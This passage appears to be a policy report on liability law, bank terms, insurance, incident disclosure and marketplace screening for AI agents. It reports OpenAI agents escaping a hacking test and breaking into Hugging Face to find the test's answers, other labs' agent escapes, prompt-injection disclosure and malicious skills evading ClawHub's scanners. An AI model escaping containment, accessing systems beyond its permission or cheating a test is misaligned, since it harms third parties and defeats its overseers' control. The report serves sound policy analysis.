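The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive counts software as a product and treats a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the agent was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The company cannot use its terms of service to avoid paying the victim.

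Three provisions address obstacles that matter for agents. Companies responsible for the same damage are each liable for all of it. A manufacturer's liability does not shrink if an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. A manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it still controls the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

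The directive covers few of the losses that attacks on agents usually cause, however.

| Loss | Does the revised directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective agent causes a physical injury | Yes |
| A defective agent causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes a firm's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
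| An attacker copies someone's private messages | No, though data-protection law may apply |
| An agent sends someone's savings to a thief | No |
| People stop using other companies' agents | No |

If another incident like those at ClawHub and Drift led to the theft of passwords, cryptocurrency and business records, most victims could therefore have no product liability claim, even if they could prove which company's software was defective. The new rules also apply only to products that companies put on the market after the deadline.

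Some countries may miss the deadline. Austria consulted on a new product liability law until 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A victim cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company before national law puts it into effect, so until Austria acts, its courts will have to rely mainly on the older law. If Germany acts first, people with the same complaint could have different rights in the two countries.

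A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove a company's fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. That would have made it easier to trace harm to its source, and the worked example suggests that tracing can matter as much as the size of the damages.

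The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists called for the directive's return, while the Greens wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a law that covers only products on the market would probably not have applied to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member of parliament Brando Benifei discusses another gap, the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

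### American law and the banks' new terms

The United States has no settled law on harm done by agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which presents case studies of agent failures, describes two legal routes that scholars have suggested: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. Unjust enrichment could be useful after a data theft because it depends on what the company gained, and victims often struggle to prove what they lost.

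Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause.

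Banks have moved faster than lawmakers. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have treated an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal, 2026). Customers are also responsible when an agent goes beyond what they allowed, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). To end that responsibility, they must withdraw the agent's permission, keep proof of this and show it to the bank if asked. Wells Fargo says customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it cannot always see the change.

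Under JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October, customers who let an outside agent into their accounts accept all the losses, including those from actions they did not intend. Citi's terms go further and leave customers with the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool. PNC and Citizens have issued similar terms or notices.

These terms put the loss on the party with the fewest ways to prevent it. A customer can choose an agent, limit its access and check the account, but cannot test the model or fix the agent's code. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told WIRED that consumers approve goals, not every click. The developer is better placed to prevent mistakes, and the bank is better placed to notice and delay an unusual transfer. Making the customer pay also gives the banks less reason to look for such transfers, as it did for British banks in Anderson's example of cash-machine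 fraud.

The banks have a reasonable case too. They did not choose the agents and cannot inspect them, and a bank that repaid every mistake would be insuring Meta's and OpenAI's products for free. The banks also have commercial motives. Colliander notes that Citi's terms do not apply to Citi's own agents, and that agents that move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest would make deposits more expensive for banks.

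US law limits how much of a loss banks can pass on to customers. Regulation E, a set of federal rules on electronic transfers, generally caps a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card at $50 if the customer reports it within two business days. But the cap covers only unauthorised transfers. A transfer doesn't qualify if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, a customer could lose the full amount of a mistaken $5,000 transfer instead of $50.

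Lawyers expect these disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. California is already examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December. Some disputes will involve no attacker. An interview in American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong product for a customer's car two days after receiving the instruction. The customer, the shop and the bank could each argue that one of the others should pay.

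### What happened when card companies moved the loss

Card companies have already made the less secure party pay for some fraud. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in an American shop. Visa, Mastercard and other networks then moved that loss to whichever side had not adopted chip technology, which makes cards harder to counterfeit because the chip produces a new code for every purchase. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only its magnetic stripe, the shop paid.

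Shops responded quickly. According to Visa, the number of US locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in March 2019. Losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at shops that had switched to chips and by 62% across all shops. The new rule probably caused much of this change, although banks were issuing chip cards at the same time and had their own reasons to reduce fraud.

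Criminals also moved to other targets. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote purchases, such as those made online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips did not cause all of the shift, but the figures fit the earlier burglar alarm example.

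The card rule was easy to enforce because the networks only had to check whether the card and the terminal supported chips. Nobody had to prove negligence or go to court. A similar rule for agents would need an equally simple fact to check. Poppy, a protocol that Meta is developing with the customer-service company Sierra, could be a starting point. It would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Meta described Poppy when asked about JPMorgan's ban on outside agents.

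Under such a rule, an agent's developer would pay for a bad transfer if the agent had not identified itself, and the bank would pay if it had refused to support the protocol. Identification alone would not stop prompt injection, because a deceived agent would still identify itself correctly. For large payments, a better test might be whether the developer can show that the user approved the exact amount and recipient. A clear rule could also make banks more willing to admit agents. Zhang and Xu point out that a company can block agents to protect its users or its own business model. If developers had to repay a bank for its losses, the bank could less easily claim that it was refusing agents for safety reasons.

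### How an insurance premium can reward care

Insurance can strengthen or weaken liability. Suppose the provider in the first example is strictly liable, victims trace every breach, and an insurer covers the $9 million the provider owes them. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $180,000 a year without the protection and $45,000 with it. The $135,000 discount is more than twice the cost of the protection, so the provider buys it.

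The discount depends on the insurer knowing whether the protection is in place. If the insurer charges every provider the same premium, each provider again compares a $60,000 cost with its own $15,000 saving and does nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by inspecting customers, refusing to pay if a customer lied about its precautions, and making the customer pay the first part of any claim. But an agent's developer can change its model or extensions overnight, so an inspection in January may not reflect the risk in June.

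Insurance also doesn't help outsiders if the provider has no legal duty to compensate them, because the provider then has no reason to insure against their losses. Where the duty exists, compulsory insurance could solve the problem of firms too poor to pay. A provider with only $500,000 might ignore a possible $9 million claim that it could not pay in full, but it would still have to pay this year's premium. It would pay $105,000 for protection and insurance together, or $180,000 for insurance alone. If it could afford neither, it would have to leave the business or find a safer way to run it.

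Some insurers are trying to use premiums this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, ties cover for agents to an audit against its own security standard, AIUC-1. Such an insurer has a reason to make its standard easy to pass, since that brings in customers, but also to make it effective, since it may have to help pay for failures. The incentive to make the standard effective is weaker if another company carries most of the insured risk.

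### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Many insurers have instead made it easier to avoid AI claims. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. Most businesses buy these policies to cover claims for injury and property damage. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CG 40 47, the broadest version described by Carrier Management (2026), removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" that arise from generative AI.

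Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Insurance News describes the 2026 renewals as the first real indication of how widely insurers will adopt the exclusions.

The exclusions probably affect attacks on agents less than their breadth suggests. A general policy covers bodily injury and property damage, and stolen data and money often count as neither. It also covers personal and advertising injury, which includes some privacy claims, so the exclusions could matter for those. Businesses usually insure against data theft with a separate cyber policy. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, argues that cyber policies, policies for technology companies' professional mistakes, and cover for company directors may still pay for various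 AI losses.

The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on how much money the company has. A large developer without insurance has to pay for a breach itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent one. A small developer may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

The exclusions may also be a step toward better insurance. Fenwick, another law firm, compares them with the early history of cyber insurance. Older policies did not explicitly include or exclude cyberattacks, so insurers first excluded them and later sold separate policies. Separate cover for agents would give insurers a reason to collect data on how agents fail, which they need to set premiums that reward care. For now, insurers may not be able to tell how much to lower the premium of a developer that invests in security.

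### When every customer claims at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. In the earlier example of 100 firms, an insurer covering all of them would pay an average of $1 million a year, or $10,000 per firm, whether or not the firms shared a model.

But the insurer also needs enough money for bad years. If the failures are independent, $5 million is enough in all but about one year in 2,000. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the insurer needs $100 million. If investors want an extra 8% a year for keeping that money available, each firm's premium rises by $4,000 in the first case and $80,000 in the second.

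| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money the insurer must keep available | $5 million | $100 million |
| Cost of keeping it available, per firm | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Premium before other costs | $14,000 | $90,000 |

Few firms would pay $90,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. An insurer could lower the price by spreading the risk over customers in unrelated businesses or by buying its own insurance, called reinsurance. It could also cap its payout for any single event, but then victims would not be fully compensated in the years when they most needed insurance.

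Charging firms higher premiums for choosing the most popular model would make them pay for part of the harm that simultaneous failures do to others. The insurer would need to know which model and extensions each customer depends on, and which suppliers hold its access tokens, but many customers do not know this themselves. The insurer should also reduce the surcharge to reflect a popular model's stronger defences.

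Governments sometimes cover losses too large for private insurers, as the US government does for part of the losses from major terrorist attacks. Similar support for AI insurance would make it cheaper, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk. Firms would also have less reason to avoid depending on the same model, unless the government charged for the support according to the risk.

### The cost to innovation and to open-source authors

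The main objection to stronger liability is that it would slow useful innovation. In the European debate, the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to phone chargers and said that nobody calls a charger innovative if it explodes. Her comparison is a fair reply for products that do more harm than good, but it does not settle whether stronger liability is worthwhile for products that do some harm and a great deal of good.

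Suppose an agent gives its users $1 million a year in benefits, earns its developer a profit of $100,000 before any compensation, and causes outsiders an average of $150,000 in losses that nobody can prevent cheaply. Society is better off with the agent, but at the current price a strictly liable developer would lose $50,000 a year and withdraw it. The developer could raise the price, since users gain far more than they pay, but competitors that victims cannot trace or sue might charge less. A negligence rule would let a careful developer stay in business but leave outsiders uncompensated.

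The objection is weaker when a cheap precaution exists. The provider in the first example would have to spend $60,000 to prevent $150,000 in losses, and an agent that cannot cover that cost is probably not worth selling. Liability can also help new products, because customers may be more willing to try an agent if someone will compensate them when it fails. Developers who are unsure what courts will demand may still spend money on unnecessary precautions, and large companies can absorb legal costs more easily than new ones. Clear rules like the card networks' would reduce both problems.

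Open-source software raises a separate difficulty for liability because many of its authors earn nothing from it. A volunteer who could face a $9 million claim over a free extension would be sensible to stop publishing. The revised Product Liability Directive avoids this by excluding free and open-source software that its author supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, so it has a reason to check the code or pay someone to maintain it.

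Small commercial developers do not get this exemption. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds software tools with the coding agent Claude Code, was about to test an email app with other users when the deadline for the new rules arrived. *Neue Produkthaftung* argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that make software. As AI makes programming easier, more people who have no legal department and little money to pay claims will legally become manufacturers.

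The exemption also leaves a gap when no company stands between the author and the user, as with OpenClaw's free skills. If a faulty skill's author is a volunteer and the marketplace earns nothing, an injured user may have nobody to sue under the directive. Holding volunteers liable would discourage honest authors and do little about malicious ones, who hide their identities. Making marketplaces liable once they earn money would put responsibility on a party that can screen uploads, but the rules still wouldn't cover free, non-commercial marketplaces.

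## Does disclosing flaws and incidents help defenders more than attackers?

Courts and insurers can make a firm pay for a security failure only if somebody outside the firm finds out about it. Disclosure could also help other firms avoid the same failure, but attackers can read it too.

Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on what a firm or researcher discloses. A flaw is a weakness in one product, such as the fault that exposed Muse users' cloud machines. Disclosing it mainly helps the product's maker, who can fix it, and its users, who can update or stop using the product. An attack method may work on many products, and once it is published, any developer can test an agent against it and any attacker can copy it. An incident is an event in which protection failed, such as the theft of tokens from Drift.

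Announcing an incident helps the people whose data leaked and other firms that want to know how likely the same failure is. The announcement can leave out the technical details, so it need not help attackers much. Cloudflare's customers could replace their credentials as soon as they learned of the Drift theft, without knowing how the thieves had got in. But the firm that had the incident gains little from announcing it and may lose customers.

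### Giving the maker time

Researchers who find a flaw commonly use coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately and publish once there is a fix or an agreed time, often 90 days, has passed. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline discourages the maker from putting it off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 1% chance each week of discovering a flaw without help, and that once they know about it, they cause $100,000 in losses every week until the maker fixes it.

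| What the researcher does | When the maker fixes the flaw | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | After 3 weeks | $300,000 |
| Tells the maker and sets no deadline | After 40 weeks | $723,000 |
| Tells the maker and sets a 13-week deadline | After 13 weeks | $87,000 |

Publishing the flaw immediately makes the maker hurry, but attackers can use it for all three weeks. With no deadline, the maker takes so long that attackers have a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw first.

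Research on ordinary software supports both parts of this reasoning. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Makers also have a financial reason to hurry. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software company's share price fell about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public, and more if no fix was ready.

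Disclosure also attracts attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in 2006 that attacks on a flaw gradually increased after its disclosure. When a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw, attacks rose suddenly and later declined. Attackers may have found the flaw by examining the fix, which many users had yet to install.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Keeping the flaws secret had not protected the first victims, but after disclosure the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times and many more people were attacked.

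The answer therefore depends largely on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that if attackers rarely find the same flaws as researchers, finding and publishing flaws may not be worthwhile. All of these studies concern software that its maker can repair and users can update.

### Why agents are a harder case

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so users may be only partly protected when the waiting period ends. In the example, suppose the researcher has instead found a method of prompt injection, and the developer's best defence after 13 weeks prevents 60% of the losses. If the researcher then publishes, attackers will cause $1,560,000 in losses over the remaining 39 weeks of the year. If the researcher says nothing more, the average loss over those weeks is about $433,000, because attackers may never discover the method.

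Publication could still be worthwhile if it persuaded deployers to protect themselves, for example by removing their agents' access to payments, and if this prevented at least 72% of the remaining losses. But if attackers had a 10% chance of finding the method each week, secrecy would achieve much less, and deployers would need to prevent only 6%. AI may be raising attackers' chances toward that level. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that AI was speeding up both the discovery and the use of security flaws.

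A second difficulty is deciding whom to tell. One family of attacks in Gray Swan's contest worked on nine models, and each model may be used in hundreds of agent products. If a researcher warned 50 companies and each had a 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Warning only the largest developers would make a leak less likely, but their smaller competitors would stay exposed and might learn of the method at the same time as attackers.

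Knowing when a developer has solved the problem is also harder. A tester can often confirm that a patch has closed an ordinary flaw, but a model that resists an attack nine times may fail on the tenth. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot correct the copies people already have. A faulty skill may have an anonymous author, so there may be nobody to warn except the marketplace.

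Publishing attack methods seems to have done limited harm so far. Google's scans of the web found little sign that attackers were using published data-theft methods.

### How one contest shared its attacks

The organisers of Gray Swan's contest gave different groups access to different sets of successful attacks, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Each partner laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but not on any closed model, meaning one that only its developer can run or license. Other researchers could ask the organisers to test a model on a larger collection of attacks.

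Under this rule, the company best able to defend against an attack receives it, and competitors don't get attacks they could use to embarrass one another. The public set contains only about 1% of the successful attacks, and the organisers had checked that it posed little danger to users of the closed models.

The rule also withholds some of the most useful material from other developers. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on their models too, but only Anthropic and the two government institutes would receive them. The institutes could pass on a general warning without the attack text, which may be the best argument for giving the institutes the full set.

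People who run Qwen are in a weaker position because the published attacks work on the model they use. They benefit if researchers use those attacks to build better defences, but they bear most of the risk of publication.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, but the public learned about it in stages over the next six weeks.

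| Date in 2026 | What became public | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent running on an unknown model had broken into Hugging Face | Users could replace their access tokens and check their accounts |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's and had been running with reduced safeguards | Other developers could check how well they contained their own tests |
| 27–28 July | A detailed timeline, and the name of an outside product whose flaw the agents had used | Security teams could look for similar activity, and the product's users could update it |
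| 26 August | OpenAI's full report and an independent study of the models' behaviour | Developers could learn which early warnings OpenAI had missed |

The first notice was useful even though nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents had carried out the attack. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face told users that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It also advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an incident, because commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack. Those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker.

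The notice may also have helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the attack. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it made the connection the next day. Until then, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own research network. The alert might have led investigators to Hugging Face anyway, but the notice gave them a public description of the intrusion to compare with their own evidence.

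OpenAI's admission on 21 July identified the models and outlined the test, but many people wanted to know more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a full transcript and wanted to know how the agent had justified its behaviour. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the post was publicity first and an admission second.

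Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's example may have prompted them to look for such incidents or made reporting them less embarrassing, or they may have been about to publish anyway.

Hugging Face's 23-page timeline followed on 27 July and gave the exact dates of the attack. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' 17,600 actions had failed. Two days later, Hugging Face revised its account to clarify that another company, Modal, had not been hacked. The agents had used an unsecured application that a customer was running on Modal. An early report can cast suspicion on a firm that did nothing wrong, and some readers will never see the correction.

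The companies allowed time for repairs before describing the flaws. Hugging Face had closed the entry points before its first notice. OpenAI reported the flaw in the outside product to its maker, JFrog, and publicly named the product a week after admitting its own involvement. JFrog has confirmed that it fixed the flaw.

OpenAI's August report said that one of its teams had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant. By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw that JFrog could fix, but companies such as Hugging Face, which the agents attacked over the following days, did not know about the escapes. A reporting law might not have helped, because the people in charge did not yet know they had anything so serious to report.

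The independent study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research was limited to 18 days ending on 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The researchers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. Other developers could learn a good deal from the study about how the models behaved. A court or an insurer would also want to know whether OpenAI had been careless, and would have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for that.

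### Why firms keep quiet

A firm that reports an incident bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. For example, if ten firms use similar agents, a report might cost the reporting firm $200,000 in legal trouble and lost business and save each of the other nine $50,000. The group would gain $250,000 overall, but the reporting firm would lose $200,000, so each firm would rather benefit from others' reports than make its own.

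Legal liability can make this worse, because anyone who wants to sue can use a frank account of what went wrong as evidence. The previous remedies therefore partly conflict with this one. Firms that speak up may also look worse than firms that stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that voluntary reporting exposes the most cooperative companies to the most scrutiny. Some incidents come out only through journalists. Mission Local says that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

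Firms risk less by disclosing incidents if they can do so anonymously. In a commentary for SC Media, Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, propose that firms describe what an agent did and which safeguards failed without naming themselves. As insurers, they would benefit from such data. They point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and near misses. US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations promptly reported to the system.

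If anonymity cut the cost of a report from $200,000 to $20,000, the firm in the example would still lose money by reporting. It might report if the other nine firms did too, since their reports could save it $450,000. An exchange could encourage reporting by admitting only firms that contribute, but the firms left out would be less well protected.

Anonymity protects deployers better than large AI developers. Thousands of firms might report that an email agent had forwarded private messages, but if a report described an unreleased model breaking into a hosting company, readers could narrow the source to a few developers. Large developers would need legal protection instead. A law could stop plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them prove the same facts with other evidence. Broader immunity would encourage more reports but reduce the pressure to prevent incidents.

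### What European law requires

Mandatory reporting avoids the free-rider problem by making every firm contribute. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report certain security problems. Before then, companies shared information about flaws mainly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

A maker must report any flaw in its product that attackers are already using, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the maker has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notice. The reports go to ENISA and to national response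 teams in the countries where the product is available. The maker must also inform affected users. Other makers whose products have the same flaw do not automatically receive the report, so they depend on the authorities to warn them.

The Act fits agents imperfectly. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so it is unclear when the 14 days for a final report would begin. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that the duty to report also depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's demonstration would not count, and an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's reply may never produce such evidence.

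Brombach adds that problems confined to a company's internal systems matter only if they could compromise products in use. A repeat of OpenAI's testing failure might therefore fall outside the Act. It is also unclear whether an agent that misbehaves without a human attacker would count as a malicious actor.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for these developers sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

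This duty could cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, depending on how regulators interpret serious harm. It does not apply to a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model, or to the author of an extension. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply to few general-purpose agents. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, which could help because models and attacks cross borders.

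### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Yet a state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

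Arnold and Llerena explain why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's agents might have met some of these conditions, but probably not all. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

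A company may therefore need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether it must report it, even though reports are meant to start such investigations. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that change what governments or the public understand about the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. They would keep the first notice short so the company could focus on containing the problem.

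They also warn against rules that give companies a reason not to look for risks. If a duty applies only to companies that carry out a risk assessment, a company can avoid the duty by not doing one. A developer that does not monitor its agents will rarely discover anything to report, so a reporting duty works better alongside a duty to monitor.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. The new proposal would require its competitors to make the kind of disclosure OpenAI had already made.

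The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, would leave the same gap. It would require reports of some losses of control, but only those that occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The size of the penalty also affects whether developers report incidents. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. If a large developer expected reporting an incident to cost it $20 million in lost business, a single fine would not give it enough reason to report, even if the state were certain to find out.

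### The Paris Call

Governments and companies have also promised to share warnings voluntarily. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 supports rapid alerts and timely information sharing about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. In the cautious wording of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline for an alert and no penalty for failing to send one. The declaration does commit governments to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could report an incident that their employer preferred to hide.

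The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even if every signatory kept its promise, alerts about Google's Gemini or Meta's Muse would depend on other laws or on the companies' goodwill.

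## Can certification and screening separate safe agents from unsafe ones?

Buyers usually hear about a flaw or an incident after they have chosen an agent, but certification and screening can inform them earlier. A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product met a standard, and the product's maker normally requests and pays for it. Screening is a marketplace's own check on what people submit. ClawHub began screening its skills in February 2026, shortly after attackers filled it with malicious ones, and its record since then shows how screening works in practice.

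### What a certificate has to do

A certificate is evidence of safety only if safe products get it more often than unsafe ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives this condition from Bayes' rule. If 60% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones hold a certificate, a buyer can't use it to distinguish between them.

To meet that condition, a certificate usually has to cost careless developers more than careful ones. In the earlier lemons example, a careful developer's agent was worth $100 a year and cost $65 to supply, while a careless developer's was worth $40. If buyers trust the certificate, a careless developer with one can charge $100 instead of $40. Both kinds of developer would want a certificate that anyone could buy for $15 per user.

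Now suppose the $15 pays for an audit that the developer may fail. A careless developer gains $60 by passing, so it will apply only if its chance of passing is above 25%. A careful developer with a 95% chance of passing makes about $18 per user on average, which is better than leaving the market. An audit that few careless developers can pass keeps most of them from applying. Free retests would deter fewer of them, because a careless developer could keep trying until it passed.

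The certificate must also lapse when the product changes, since an audit of the old version may say little about the new one.

### How ClawHub screens skills

In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. A language model reads each skill's instructions and code and summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily in case a harmless skill turns malicious. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary language does not match any virus signature.

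ClawHub later added ClawScan, an AI reviewer that gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Since June, ClawScan has weighed the results of three scanners, according to OpenClaw. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, and a static scanner searches for dangerous patterns without running the code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risks such as hidden instructions and excessive access. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and do not automatically block a skill.

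The scanners rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared their results on 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of them, VirusTotal 8% and the static scanner 7%, but only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners detect different risks. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show which scanner was right, because ClawScan's verdicts also come from a language model, which bases them partly on the scanners' results.

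Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, used human judgement instead. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which gave definite cause for concern. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of other skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
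| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Static scanner | 22% | 5% |

The reviewers found cause for concern in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They used a broad standard that included privacy problems, so not all of these skills were malware. The pool contained only skills whose files had not changed since March, and the scanners may do better or worse on newer ones.

### What still got through

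Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following share prices. Both used the original campaign's trick of falsely requiring users to install another program, but with new malware and a new server. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

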